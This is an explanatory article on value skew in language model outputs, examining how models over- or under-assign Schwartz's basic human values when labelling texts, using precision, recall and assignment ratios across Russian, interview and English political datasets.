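# Value skew in language model outputs, and whether telling a model that no value is good or bad corrects it

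## What does it mean for a language model to assign values unevenly?

Researchers use large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to tag the values in speeches and social media posts, and social scientists have them fill in questionnaires in place of people. In this research, a value is a broad goal that guides a person's choices, such as security, pleasure or power. Calling a goal a value doesn't imply approval, so wanting above all to be in charge counts as much as wanting above all to help.

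A value skew is a systematic difference between how often a model assigns each value and how often a human reference does. The human reference is the set of human labels or survey answers used for comparison. Suppose a person writes that she has applied for head of department because she is tired of carrying out other people's decisions, and because nobody ignores an email from the head. Human readers say the text expresses power. A model answers "achievement", since a promotion is a success, or "benevolence", since heads of department look after their staff. One such answer proves little, and human readers also disagree with each other. But if the model chooses benevolence more often than the readers do over hundreds of texts, and power less often, it has a value skew in which it over-assigns benevolence and under-assigns power.

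### Schwartz's ten values

The list of values usually comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values by the type of goal each one expresses.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
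| Achievement | Success through showing competence by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
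| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top. The closer two values are on the circle, the more similar the motives behind them. Achievement is next to power because pursuing success tends to strengthen one's authority over others, and authority helps with success. Achievement is across from benevolence because pursuing success also tends to get in the way of helping people in need. The circle can be summarized by two oppositions, self-enhancement against self-transcendence and openness to change against conservation. Tradition and conformity share a single wedge, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values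 opposite (Schwartz, 2022). Newer datasets often divide the same circle into 19 or 20 categories, splitting power into dominance and resources.

The department head's case falls on one of these borders. Schwartz notes that achievement and power both concern social esteem. Achievement is about actively demonstrating good performance, whereas power is about reaching or keeping a dominant position. An applicant expresses achievement if she wants to prove that she can run a department, and power if she wants her emails answered. A reader cannot tell from the promotion alone which value she is expressing.

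The theory does not rank the ten values morally; each is a desirable goal to whoever holds it. People do rank them by importance. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, collected importance ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 nations, and students in 54. Benevolence ranked highest and power lowest in all three sets. These ratings reflect what people say guides their own lives, so power's low rank does not make it a vice. According to Schwartz, people decide what is good or bad by what it does for the values they cherish.

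### Names, definitions and stance

A value's definition specifies a goal, but its name is an ordinary word that can also connote approval or disapproval. In everyday English, "benevolence" is praise, while "power" and "hedonism" often imply disapproval. These connotations do not match the definitions very well. A manager who likes being the one who signs things off holds power values, and there is nothing sinister about that. Benevolence in Schwartz's sense means caring about the people one deals with regularly, so a gangster devoted to his family holds benevolence values. Connotation is one proposed cause of value skew, along with later training and confusion between neighbouring values.

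How much a model can rely on a value's name depends on what the prompt supplies. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, showed models the ten names without definitions, which leaves a lot of room for the names' connotations to affect the answers. The labelling instructions in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) define each value and list exclusions. Advice about comfort or stress relief does not count as hedonism unless enjoyment is the main goal, and trying something new does not count as stimulation unless excitement is the point. A rule in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) goes further by never letting the mere mention of "benevolence" or "security" raise a text's score.

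Survey designers faced the same difficulty long before language models. Their portrait questionnaires mostly describe a person without naming the value. In the version documented by GESIS, a German social science institute, the power item describes someone who wants respect and wants people to do what he or she says. The tradition item, however, states that tradition is important to the person.

Whether a text expresses a value is also separate from whether it supports that value. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) told their annotators that a sentence that violates a value still expresses it. Their example was "I never went to church", which expresses tradition while contradicting it. They therefore trained two classifiers for Reddit posts, one to detect whether a value is relevant and another to detect whether the post is for or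 against it. With only the first classifier, a forum for abolishing the monarchy would seem highly conformist, but the second shows that its members strongly oppose conformity.

Other researchers use different criteria for whether a text reflects a value. *MAVEN* (2026) scores each detailed value label as violated, not reflected, or positively reflected. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used news and manifesto sentences in which annotators had marked each value as attained or constrained, and merged the two marks into a single label for presence. *Personalized Alignment*, by contrast, treats a text as reflecting a value if the text supports that value.

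These choices can create a skew by themselves. A post complaining about a power-mad boss expresses power under Borenstein's rule but would score low on power under the rule in *Personalized Alignment*. If the human labellers followed the first rule and the model in effect followed the second, power would look under-assigned even though the model had interpreted the post correctly. Benevolence would presumably be less affected, since people complain about it less often.

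### Four different tasks

"Assigning a value" covers several jobs, and a model that is skewed in one need not be skewed in another.

The simplest way for a model to assign values is to label a text. As Chetvergov and colleagues describe the task, the model has to say which value the situation expresses, without considering its own preferences or whether the situation is morally acceptable. Human labels for the same texts serve as the reference.

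Inferring a person's values requires going beyond what a text states. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the physician reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B rated him as more concerned for others than human participants did, by 0.87 to 1.16 points on a six-point scale, and as less motivated to harm the colleague. These are motives rather than Schwartz values, but rating them also requires inferring what a person cares about. When the physician kept quiet, the model rated him lower than humans did on every motive, including the kind ones, so its ratings were not uniformly favorable.

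When a model drafts advice or a story, it puts values into the text itself. New text has no "correct" label, so its values have to be compared with something else, such as the values of the user who asked. *Personalized Alignment* uses a labelling prompt to rate each response from 1 to 6 on 19 values, then compares the ratings with the user's own profile.

Finally, a model can answer a survey, either as itself or as someone else. When it answers as someone else, there is a fairly clear standard, which is how real people answered. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 406 survey items to compare the distribution of simulated people's answers with that of real people's. If the simulated public is kinder than the real one, the model is wrong about the public. This standard doesn't apply when a model answers as itself, because a model that rates benevolence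 as very important to it isn't estimating anyone else's values. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, similarly separate research that tests the model itself from research that uses it as a tool for profiling people.

The meaning of "itself" depends on the model's training. A base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. A later stage, called post-training, turns it into a helpful and harmless assistant. Most models the public uses have gone through post-training.

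### Precision, recall and the assignment ratio

In the labelling task, skew is measured by counting labels. For a value such as power, the predicted count is the number of texts the model labels as power, the reference count is the number humans label as power, and the hits are the texts that both label as power.

Precision is hits divided by the predicted count: of the texts the model called power, the share it got right. Recall is hits divided by the reference count: of the texts the humans called power, the share the model found. Researchers often publish these two figures for each value and leave out the raw counts, but the comparison between the counts is easy to get back. Rearranging the definitions gives

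predicted count = hits / precision

reference count = hits / recall

and dividing the first by the second, the hits cancel:

assignment ratio = predicted count / reference count = recall / precision

The ratio of recall to precision is above 1 when the model over-assigns a value and below 1 when it under-assigns it. Suppose 20 texts express power according to the human reference, and the model labels 12 texts as power, 9 of them correctly. Recall is 9/20, or 0.45, and precision is 9/12, or 0.75. The ratio is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, which equals 12/20, the number of texts the model labels as power divided by the number in the human reference.

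The formula holds up on real data. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. For universalism the pooled recall was 0.475 and the precision 0.833, so the ratio is 0.57. They also report that universalism made up 5.8% of the models' valid labels against 10% of the reference, which gives 0.58. (The small gap is there because the models failed to return a usable label about 1% of the time.)

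The ratio measures only frequency. A model could label 20 texts as power, get 19 of them wrong, and still have a perfect ratio of 1. The opposite problem, a score that reflects accuracy but hides skew, is more common. Many researchers in this field lead with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which does not change if the two swap places. A model with recall of 0.45 and precision of 0.75 under-assigns power by 40%, and a model with recall of 0.75 and precision of 0.45 over-assigns it by 67%, but both have an F1 of 0.56.

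### One label or many

What a ratio means also depends on how many labels the task allows. Chetvergov and colleagues required one main value per text. Apart from occasional unusable answers, the model's labels therefore add up to the same total as the human ones, so every label that one value gains is one that another loses. In their data, models labeled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence and 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In this format, a low ratio for universalism cannot by itself show whether models avoid universalism or favor benevolence, because both would produce the same counts.

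Other datasets allow several labels per item. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers judge each of 9,324 arguments for 54 values, and grouped those values into 20 categories. An argument about courts upholding broad state powers during epidemics carries both "Power: dominance" and "Universalism: concern". Because a model can assign more labels in total than humans do, it can over-assign every value at once.

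*Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* (Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert, 2025) reports the extreme case, a baseline that assigns all 20 categories to every argument in an earlier, smaller version of that dataset. Its recall is 1.00 and its average precision is 0.18, so it assigns about 5.6 labels for each one that humans assigned. It over-assigns power, but it also over-assigns everything else, so the extra power labels are not evidence of a preference for power.

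Actual models drift in the same way. Senthilkumar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to choose among the 54 specific values. Without examples in the prompt, its average recall was 0.30 and its precision 0.26, which suggests it assigned not far from as many labels as humans did. When the prompt included examples, the same model's recall on the same arguments rose to 0.53 and its precision fell to 0.15, so it was probably assigning several times as many labels as before. These estimates come from dividing average recall by average precision, which is only a rough guide.

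Where a task allows many labels, each value's ratio of model labels to human labels should be compared with the model's overall rate, which is all the labels it gave divided by all the labels the humans gave. Suppose the humans find power in 20 texts and benevolence in 40, while the model finds power in 24 and benevolence in 80. The model over-assigns both values, with ratios of 1.2 and 2.0, and its overall rate is 104/60, or 1.73. Dividing each ratio by that rate gives 0.69 for power and 1.15 for benevolence, which reveals a skew against power that the raw ratios don't show.

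Even the relative figure can mislead when some values are much rarer than others. Many classifiers assign a label whenever its estimated probability passes 0.5, and Yeste and Rosso point out that this rule systematically under-predicts rare labels. Hedonism and humility are rare in news and manifestos, so a classifier may miss them for reasons unrelated to disapproval. The label-everything baseline errs the other way, with its highest ratios for the rarest values. Comparing values that are about equally common avoids most of this problem, as does using a balanced test set like Chetvergov's.

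A bias-constraint prompt includes a sentence instructing the model not to favour any value, for example by stating that no value is good or bad. This sentence might only make the model assign every value label less often, which would lower the raw ratio for benevolence but leave the model favouring benevolence over power as much as before.

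## Which values do models assign too often or too rarely when they label text?

Published results only partly support the usual suspicion that models assign pleasant-sounding values too often. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that models implicitly treat some values as negative and assign them too rarely, and assign others too often because they have positive connotations in the training data. If so, benevolence and universalism should have assignment ratios above 1, and power and hedonism below 1. The results agree with this prediction for some values and contradict it for others, and the values that agree differ between datasets.

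### A balanced test in Russian

Chetvergov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They gave 21 models the same prompt and 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each of ten values. The instructions were in Russian, but the values were named in English and not defined. Each model had to rank the three values that best fit each text. Phi-3-Medium gave a usable answer only 58% of the time, so the error analysis covers the 20,000 answers from the other 20 models.

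Every text also has labels from two of twelve human annotators, who worked independently and picked one main value per text. At least one of the two chose the reference value for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

The models' first choice matched the reference value 68.3% of the time, and one of their three choices matched it 89.2% of the time. When the first choice was wrong, the second or third was usually correct. Gemma-4-26B did best, with 85.9% of its first choices correct.

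Chetvergov and colleagues report what share of the models' first choices went to universalism and to tradition, and how the shares of the four higher-order groups rose or fell. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| Value or group | Share of reference labels | Share of model labels | Assignment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 10% | 5.8% | 0.58 |
| Tradition | 10% | 6.7% | 0.67 |
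| Achievement and power | 19.95% | 19.81% | 0.99 |
| Security and conformity | 19.9% | 20.2% | 1.02 |
| Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism | 30.1% | 35.0% | 1.16 |
| Benevolence | 10% | 12.4% | 1.24 |

As with universalism, models miss many tradition texts (recall 0.605) but are rarely wrong when they use the label (precision 0.907). They assign benevolence too often. Its recall of 0.818 is the highest of any value, but its 12.4% share implies a precision of about 0.66, so roughly one benevolence label in three is wrong.

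Most of the wrong benevolence labels were on universalism texts. Models labelled 29.5% of those texts as benevolence, or about 590 of 2,000 answers, and used the label wrongly about 830 times over the whole test set. The other eight values combined therefore account for about 240 wrong benevolence labels, or 1.5% of 16,000 answers. If models favoured the label because the word sounds pleasant, they should also apply it regularly to texts about power, achievement or hedonism, but they seldom do.

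### Eight recurring confusions

Raw counts of confusions can mislead, because a model that overuses one label will often assign it wrongly. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore compared the counts with a null model, a simulation in which errors have no pattern beyond how many errors each language model made on each value's texts and how many times it used each label wrongly. They kept both counts fixed and shuffled each model's wrong labels among its wrong answers 10,000 times.

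Suppose a model makes 300 errors. Fifty are on universalism texts, and 60 of the wrong labels are "benevolence". Shuffling the wrong labels randomly among the errors would put about 10 of those benevolence labels on universalism texts (60 × 50/300), or slightly more, since "benevolence" can't be a wrong label for a benevolence text. If the actual count is 30, the model confuses universalism with benevolence about three times as often as expected from its overuse of the benevolence label alone.

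Ten values allow 90 possible confusions, counting each direction separately. After correction for multiple tests, sixteen exceeded the null in the pooled data, and eight of those did so consistently across models. Of these eight, the strongest were tradition labelled as conformity, at 4.48 times the null, and security labelled as power, at 4.28 times. The other six ranged from 2.15 to 3.48 times. All eight persisted in the 611 texts where both annotators had chosen the reference value.

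Models confuse several pairs of values mostly in one direction. They labelled 16.5% of conformity texts as security but only 1.9% of security texts as conformity. Similarly, they labelled 13.7% of tradition texts as conformity but only 2.3% of conformity texts as tradition. They confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, labelling 18.2% of stimulation texts as hedonism and 14.5% of hedonism texts as stimulation. Overall, 50.9% of errors were to a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4% under the null hypothesis.

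The null model preserves each model's label preferences. If the connotations of "benevolence" pulled a model towards that label uniformly, the pull would therefore appear in both the real and the shuffled data, and the test would not detect it. The eight confusions are the part of the pattern that such a pull can't explain.

To find out what caused six of the confusions, the researchers examined the 62 texts on which at least ten of the 20 models made the same mistake.

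| Reference value | Models' label | Texts | What the models tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 23 | Read concern for everyone as care between individuals |
| Conformity | Security | 11 | Replace the rule with the safety it brings |
| Security | Power | 9 | Read protective control as dominance |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 9 | Notice the pleasure and miss the novelty |
| Tradition | Conformity | 8 | Reduce an inherited custom to obedience |
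| Achievement | Self-direction | 2 | Notice the independent work and miss the goal |

In the largest group of errors, a model might read a demand for equal access as charity and label it benevolence. The mistake is understandable, because "benevolence" in everyday English includes goodwill towards strangers, and the prompt didn't give Schwartz's narrower definition. The human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples open while they worked. A person given only the names of the ten values might well have made the same error.

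The pooled figures also don't show how widely the models differed. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Avoidance of an unflattering word could explain SOLAR's errors but not Granite's. Errors were hardly more alike within model families than across them. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, had comparatively low rates of most of the eight confusions. The models singled out in the results are all fairly small, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

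### How the connotation prediction fares

Benevolence seems to fit the prediction, but universalism doesn't. Models assign universalism little more than half as often as they should, even though it is among the most respectable values. Models may choose "benevolence" more often because it is a warmer word than the dry, technical "universalism". That explanation is hard to rule out, but it weakens the theory, because we would have to rank approved words by warmth before using it to predict anything.

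The results for the disliked values are harder to explain as avoidance. If models avoided the word "power", they should label power texts as security, but they label security texts as power instead. They also label a larger share of stimulation texts as hedonism than of hedonism texts as stimulation. Achievement and power together make up nearly the same share of the reference labels (19.95%) and the models' labels (19.81%). This combined share could hide a drop in power and a matching rise in achievement, but the known confusions suggest the opposite, since models label some security texts as power and some achievement texts as self-direction.

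There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. The first is that the way the texts were selected makes a skew shared by most models hard to see. Chetvergov and colleagues began with 70,649 texts and had ValueLlama, a model specialised in labelling values, assign a value to each. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them again. From the texts on which the two models agreed, the researchers showed annotators only the 100 highest-scoring ones for each value, with a limit of 60 from any one source. If most models label a certain kind of power text as achievement, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini would probably do so too, and those texts would be missing from the 100 selected for power.

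The other is the tone of the material. Of the 1,000 texts, 521 came from a collection about sensitive topics and 306 from messages classed as inappropriate. In texts like these, power presumably often means threats or bullying, so an unpleasant-sounding label suits them. A text about a department head who wants people to answer her emails would be a much better test of whether models avoid the word, but this dataset probably contains few like it. Tone might even help explain why models label security as power. Connotation would then lead models to give unpleasant texts unpleasant labels, which is a different claim from saying that they use those labels too rarely.

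### GPT-4 on Russian social media posts

The skewed values are different in a dataset with a different format. *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) used GPT-4, now an old model, to label posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. GPT-4 judged each post five times and could assign several values to it. For each value, three experts judged whether each post in a separate set of 200 expressed it.

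Milkova and Rudnev report precision and recall for every value, which is rare in this field. They do so at several thresholds, including one that counts a value as present if at least three of GPT-4's five runs assigned it and one that requires all five. The ratios below use label counts calculated from those figures. The counts come out as whole numbers and add up to the totals the paper reports, which are 735 GPT-4 labels at the three-run threshold and 371 at the five-run threshold.

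| Value | Posts the experts marked | Ratio, at least 3 of 5 runs | Ratio, all 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 14 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Self-direction | 41 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Stimulation | 25 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Power | 25 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Hedonism | 28 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence | 77 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Security | 36 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Achievement | 39 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Conformity | 22 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tradition | 40 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
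| All values | 347 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

At the looser threshold, GPT-4 assigns every value too often, giving about two labels for each one the experts gave. The stricter threshold is easier to interpret because GPT-4 and the experts give nearly the same total number of labels. At that threshold, GPT-4 assigns power more often than the experts do and benevolence slightly less often, which is the reverse of what connotation predicts. It assigns hedonism less often than the experts do, as predicted, and universalism much more often.

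Universalism is the most under-assigned value in one Russian dataset and the most over-assigned in the other. The labeling format probably explains much of this difference, since the word's connotations can't have changed that much between the two. When a model has to choose one value, it picks benevolence over universalism, whereas GPT-4 could assign both. Universalism was also the rarest value in the experts' labels, with only 14 posts, so a few dozen false positives are enough to produce a ratio of 5.

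Tradition and self-direction make a fairer comparison, since the experts found tradition in 40 posts and self-direction in 41. At the looser threshold, GPT-4 found tradition in 51 posts and self-direction in 143. This pattern of favouring self-direction over tradition matches the Chetvergov results, where tradition received a third fewer labels and the combined share of the three openness values rose by nearly five percentage points.

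The skew toward openness to change also appears in another sample of 1,000 posts, for which three new experts could assign several values per post. Milkova and Rudnev counted the posts where GPT-4's labels shared no higher-order group with the experts' labels. GPT-4 assigned openness to change instead to 9.9% of the posts that the experts labelled as conservation, 10% of the self-transcendence posts and 8.3% of the self-enhancement posts. For example, the experts labelled a post about really wanting to be healthy as conservation because they thought the wish reflected a fear of illness, while GPT-4 seems to have treated it as self-improvement. GPT-4 also tended to treat posts about exhaustion, or about longing for a heart-to-heart talk, as posts about personal growth.

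The same count includes what may be the most direct test of connotation available. If GPT-4 favored kindness-related values, it should have labeled self-enhancement posts (about power and achievement) as self-transcendence (about benevolence and universalism) more often than the reverse. It did so in 3 of 145 self-enhancement posts (2.1%) and made the opposite switch in 11 of 592 self-transcendence posts (1.9%). The counts are small, but the similar rates show no sign of a preference.

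Weak evidence suggests that models may lean toward openness values in English as well. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* developed its labelling instructions by repeatedly comparing human annotators' labels with the model's. The final definitions of self-direction, stimulation and hedonism all include exclusions, such as the rule that considering options doesn't by itself count as self-direction. People usually add such rules only after seeing a label applied where it doesn't belong.

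A model's labelling skew can carry over to another model trained on its labels. Milkova and Rudnev trained a smaller classifier on GPT-4's labels, and it assigned openness to change to 16% of the posts in which experts saw conservation values. When they ran it on about 1.1 million posts, stimulation ranked near the top and security near the bottom, the reverse of their positions in surveys of Russians. Milkova and Rudnev suggest that people may not write most about the values they consider most important. That is plausible, but a labelling skew towards openness would produce the same reversal.

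Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, compared several language models on non-English posts and found that the models differed in how they interpreted values. GPT-4's ratios therefore shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

### Security in long interviews

Kostina and colleagues, who raised the connotation idea, found their clearest skew in security, a value that idea barely covers. They used 12 interviews with people in China, each about two hours long, which translators had put into English. Six experts independently picked the most prominent values in each interview, and a majority vote produced the top three. Four open-weight models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families did the same task. All four assigned security far more often than the experts did. The other discrepancies varied by value and by model.

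The subject matter of the interviews offers a simpler explanation for the excess of security labels than the word's reassuring connotation. The interviewers asked about hopes, anxieties and the social problems people's families faced, which is bound to produce a lot of talk about safety and stability. A model that counts mentions will rank security highly even if the speaker cares more about something else. Benevolence and universalism are at least as reassuring as security, yet Kostina and colleagues report no comparable excess for them. GPT-4 also assigned security less readily than most other values on VKontakte, which suggests that there is no general tendency to over-assign it. Twelve interviews are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

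### Political texts in English

Work on English text mostly uses the dataset from *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026). Specialists in values research used Schwartz's 19 refined values to label 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Several teams have tested models on an English version of the dataset.

*Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) comes closest to measuring skew directly. In its system, a language model first uses two of Schwartz's articles to write descriptions of the values, and experts correct the descriptions. A second step detects the values in a text, and a third rates how strongly the text supports or resists each one. The paper tests the system on 7,600 short texts, using Llama 4 Scout.

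Micro-averaged scores pool the labels for all 19 values. Value Lens had a micro recall of 0.48 and a micro precision of 0.25, so it assigned 1.9 labels for every label the experts assigned. The comparison system was BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, trained on labelled examples. It had a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 0.40, so it assigned about 0.6 labels for every expert label. The two systems' micro F1 scores were nearly the same, at 0.33 and 0.31, even though Value Lens assigned too many labels and BERT too few.

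Value Lens's extra labels are probably not spread evenly across values. Its precision rises from 0.25 to 0.32 when averaged over the 19 values, so that rare and common labels count equally, which means the labels it uses most are less reliable than its average label. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues publish only F1 scores for individual values, so we can't tell which labels these are. Personal security, for instance, has an F1 of 0.10, which could come from recall of 0.06 and precision of 0.30, or the reverse. In the first case Value Lens assigns the value a fifth as often as the experts do, and in the second case five times as often.

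*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests whether surrounding text or a larger model improves labelling on the same source. It compares three language models that were given only a prompt with one-line definitions against two versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, that were trained on the task. The scores below are F1 averaged over the 19 values.

| Model | Sentence alone | Up to two sentences either side | Document |
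|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (trained) | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa large (trained) | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

Providing the full article helped the trained models but made the prompted ones slightly worse. The prompted models may have attached values from the rest of the article to the sentence they were labeling. That would increase over-assignment, but F1 scores aren't enough to confirm it. Model size made little difference, with the 123-billion-parameter model beating the 12-billion one by only 0.01 on single sentences. All three prompted models are well out of date, so their low scores are weak evidence about current systems.

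Context helped most with values that an isolated sentence often leaves implicit. Giving the smaller DeBERTa the document raised its F1 by 0.10 for hedonism and 0.09 for tradition. Some of the models' trouble with these values must therefore come from missing information rather than from how the words sound.

The best score from any system also varied a lot by value. It was 0.59 for protecting nature, 0.42 for power over resources and 0.35 for power as dominance, but only 0.29 for each of the two benevolence categories, 0.18 for humility and 0.13 for avoiding upsetting other people. Power was evidently not among the harder values to recognise. However, most of these top scores came from the trained DeBERTa models, so they reflect how difficult the categories are more than which values a prompted model tends to assign.

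Individual errors go in different directions. In one sentence, a minister argues that maintaining living standards requires immigration. DeBERTa labelled it as caring benevolence when given only the sentence, while the experts had marked societal security. It chose the right label once the input also included the document and a definition of societal security. But the same definition led it to add societal security to another sentence from that article, in which a commissioner admits that irregular arrivals need better handling. The experts had marked only conformity to rules there. Naming a value in the input can evidently make a model assign it more often.

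### What is missing for English

Nobody appears to have published precision and recall for each value, or any other measure of the direction of error, for a current language model on texts originally written in English. Yeste and Rosso describe the documents in the political dataset as English, but their totals match those of the full nine-language collection, so much of the text is presumably translated.

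Researchers have also compared models with people on social media posts, but the published results don't show whether the models rate values too high or too low. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared a model's value ratings with human ones on 4,503 posts from Twitter/X. The model's root mean squared error against the human consensus was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for an individual annotator. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so this measure doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Whose Values?* (2025) gathered 32,370 annotations of social media posts from 1,079 people and found little agreement between the people and the models. The people also agreed little with one another, which makes it harder to say whose labels a model is skewed against.

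Filling the gap for political texts might not require running more models. Yeste and Rosso have released their models' predictions as far as the dataset's licence allows, so anyone with access to the expert labels could count how often each model assigned power and benevolence.

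## How far can human labels show that the model is the one that is skewed?

Counting the released predictions would show how far the models' labels differ from the experts', but not whose labels are wrong. If a model labels power 40% less often than the experts do, the model may be applying the label too rarely, or the experts may be reading too much power into the texts.

### How much people agree

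People often disagree about which value to assign to a text. In the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues, the two annotators of each text picked the same value only 62.4% of the time, even though they had definitions in view.

Agreement on ordinary social media posts seems lower still, though it was measured differently. In *Whose Values?*, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from real Twitter/X feeds, covering 5,211 posts in total. After some training and a short qualifying test, they scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 refined values. The researchers then compared how different raters ranked the 19 values for the same post, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

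| Who or what a person's ratings are compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given only a prompt | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, further trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| Predictions personalised to the rater | 0.334 |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most ratings are 0, so if two people each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any value, they agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined and the pair is left out of the average. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

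Some of the disagreement between raters is real, though. One post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it was about gratitude to people who inspire us, and another thought it was about the player's success. A model that answered "achievement" would seem right to the second rater but skewed to the first.

The personalised predictions in the last row estimate what a particular person would see in a post. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on every value. The researchers identified the main ways those ratings differed and chose 25 questions that captured them, such as how much a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays reflects hedonism. Everyone in the main study answered the 25 questions. A separate statistical model for each value then combined a person's answers with the further-trained GPT-4o's ratings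 of a new post.

People agreed with these predictions more than they agreed with one another, but personalisation accounts for only a small part of the gap. An estimate of the average opinion is less erratic than any one person's rating, and the further-trained GPT-4o reached 0.294 without any information about the rater. Personalisation added the remaining 0.04, and it might add less for new raters, because the researchers tested the predictions on new posts but not on new people. Still, the gain suggests that some disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than carelessness.

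### When models find more than people do

Skorski and Landowska (2025) argue in *Beyond Human Judgment* that people miss a great deal that models find. Their study uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. None of these corresponds to Schwartz's power or hedonism, so the results don't directly test the disliked values, but the labelling task is similar.

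They took about 106,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news excerpts that nearly 700 people had annotated, and had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label them too. All three models date from 2025 or earlier. Instead of assuming that the majority was right, Skorski and Landowska treated the true label of each text as unknown. Their Bayesian method estimates how often each annotator misses a foundation or marks it wrongly, and gives the reliable annotators more weight. For each text,

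probability that the foundation is present ∝ how common it is overall × the probability of each annotator's answer if it is present

with the annotators' probabilities all multiplied together. The method makes the same calculation for "absent" and compares the two. Each language model enters as one more annotator.

By this estimate, the models missed a foundation in 19.4% of the texts that expressed it, and people missed it in 52.7%. The models also marked a foundation in 16.1% of the texts that lacked it, compared with 10.1% for people. If the estimate is right, a model can seem to assign a value too often because people often miss it.

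How much this explains depends on how common the value is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts express care. At those average error rates, a model would mark 161 of them and 129 of the others, or 290 in total, while a typical person would mark about 175. The model's assignment ratio would be 1.65 against the person's labels and 1.45 against the true ones, so most of the excess would be the model's own error. If 500 of the texts expressed care, the model would mark about 484 and the person about 287. The ratio against the person's labels would hardly change, at 1.68, but the model's total would be close to the true count.

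One weakness of the estimated truth is that the model's own answers help determine it. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect old one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) lists this as a source of bias, and its definition of a reference standard excludes the new test's result. The problem is probably worst for the news excerpts, which had only 1.3 human annotations each on average, so the model's answer was often one of only two or three.

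### The expert who sided with the models

Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to judge selected posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert sided with the models in most cases, though the paper gives no count.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because posts chosen because the model found more can show what people missed but not what the model missed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that rechecking only the disagreements produces biased estimates. The FDA suggests rechecking all the disagreements, in both directions, along with a random sample of the cases where the two tests agree. The model could also be skewed even if the expert upheld it on most of the posts. If the expert had upheld it on 60 posts out of 100, the other 40 would still be over-assignments.

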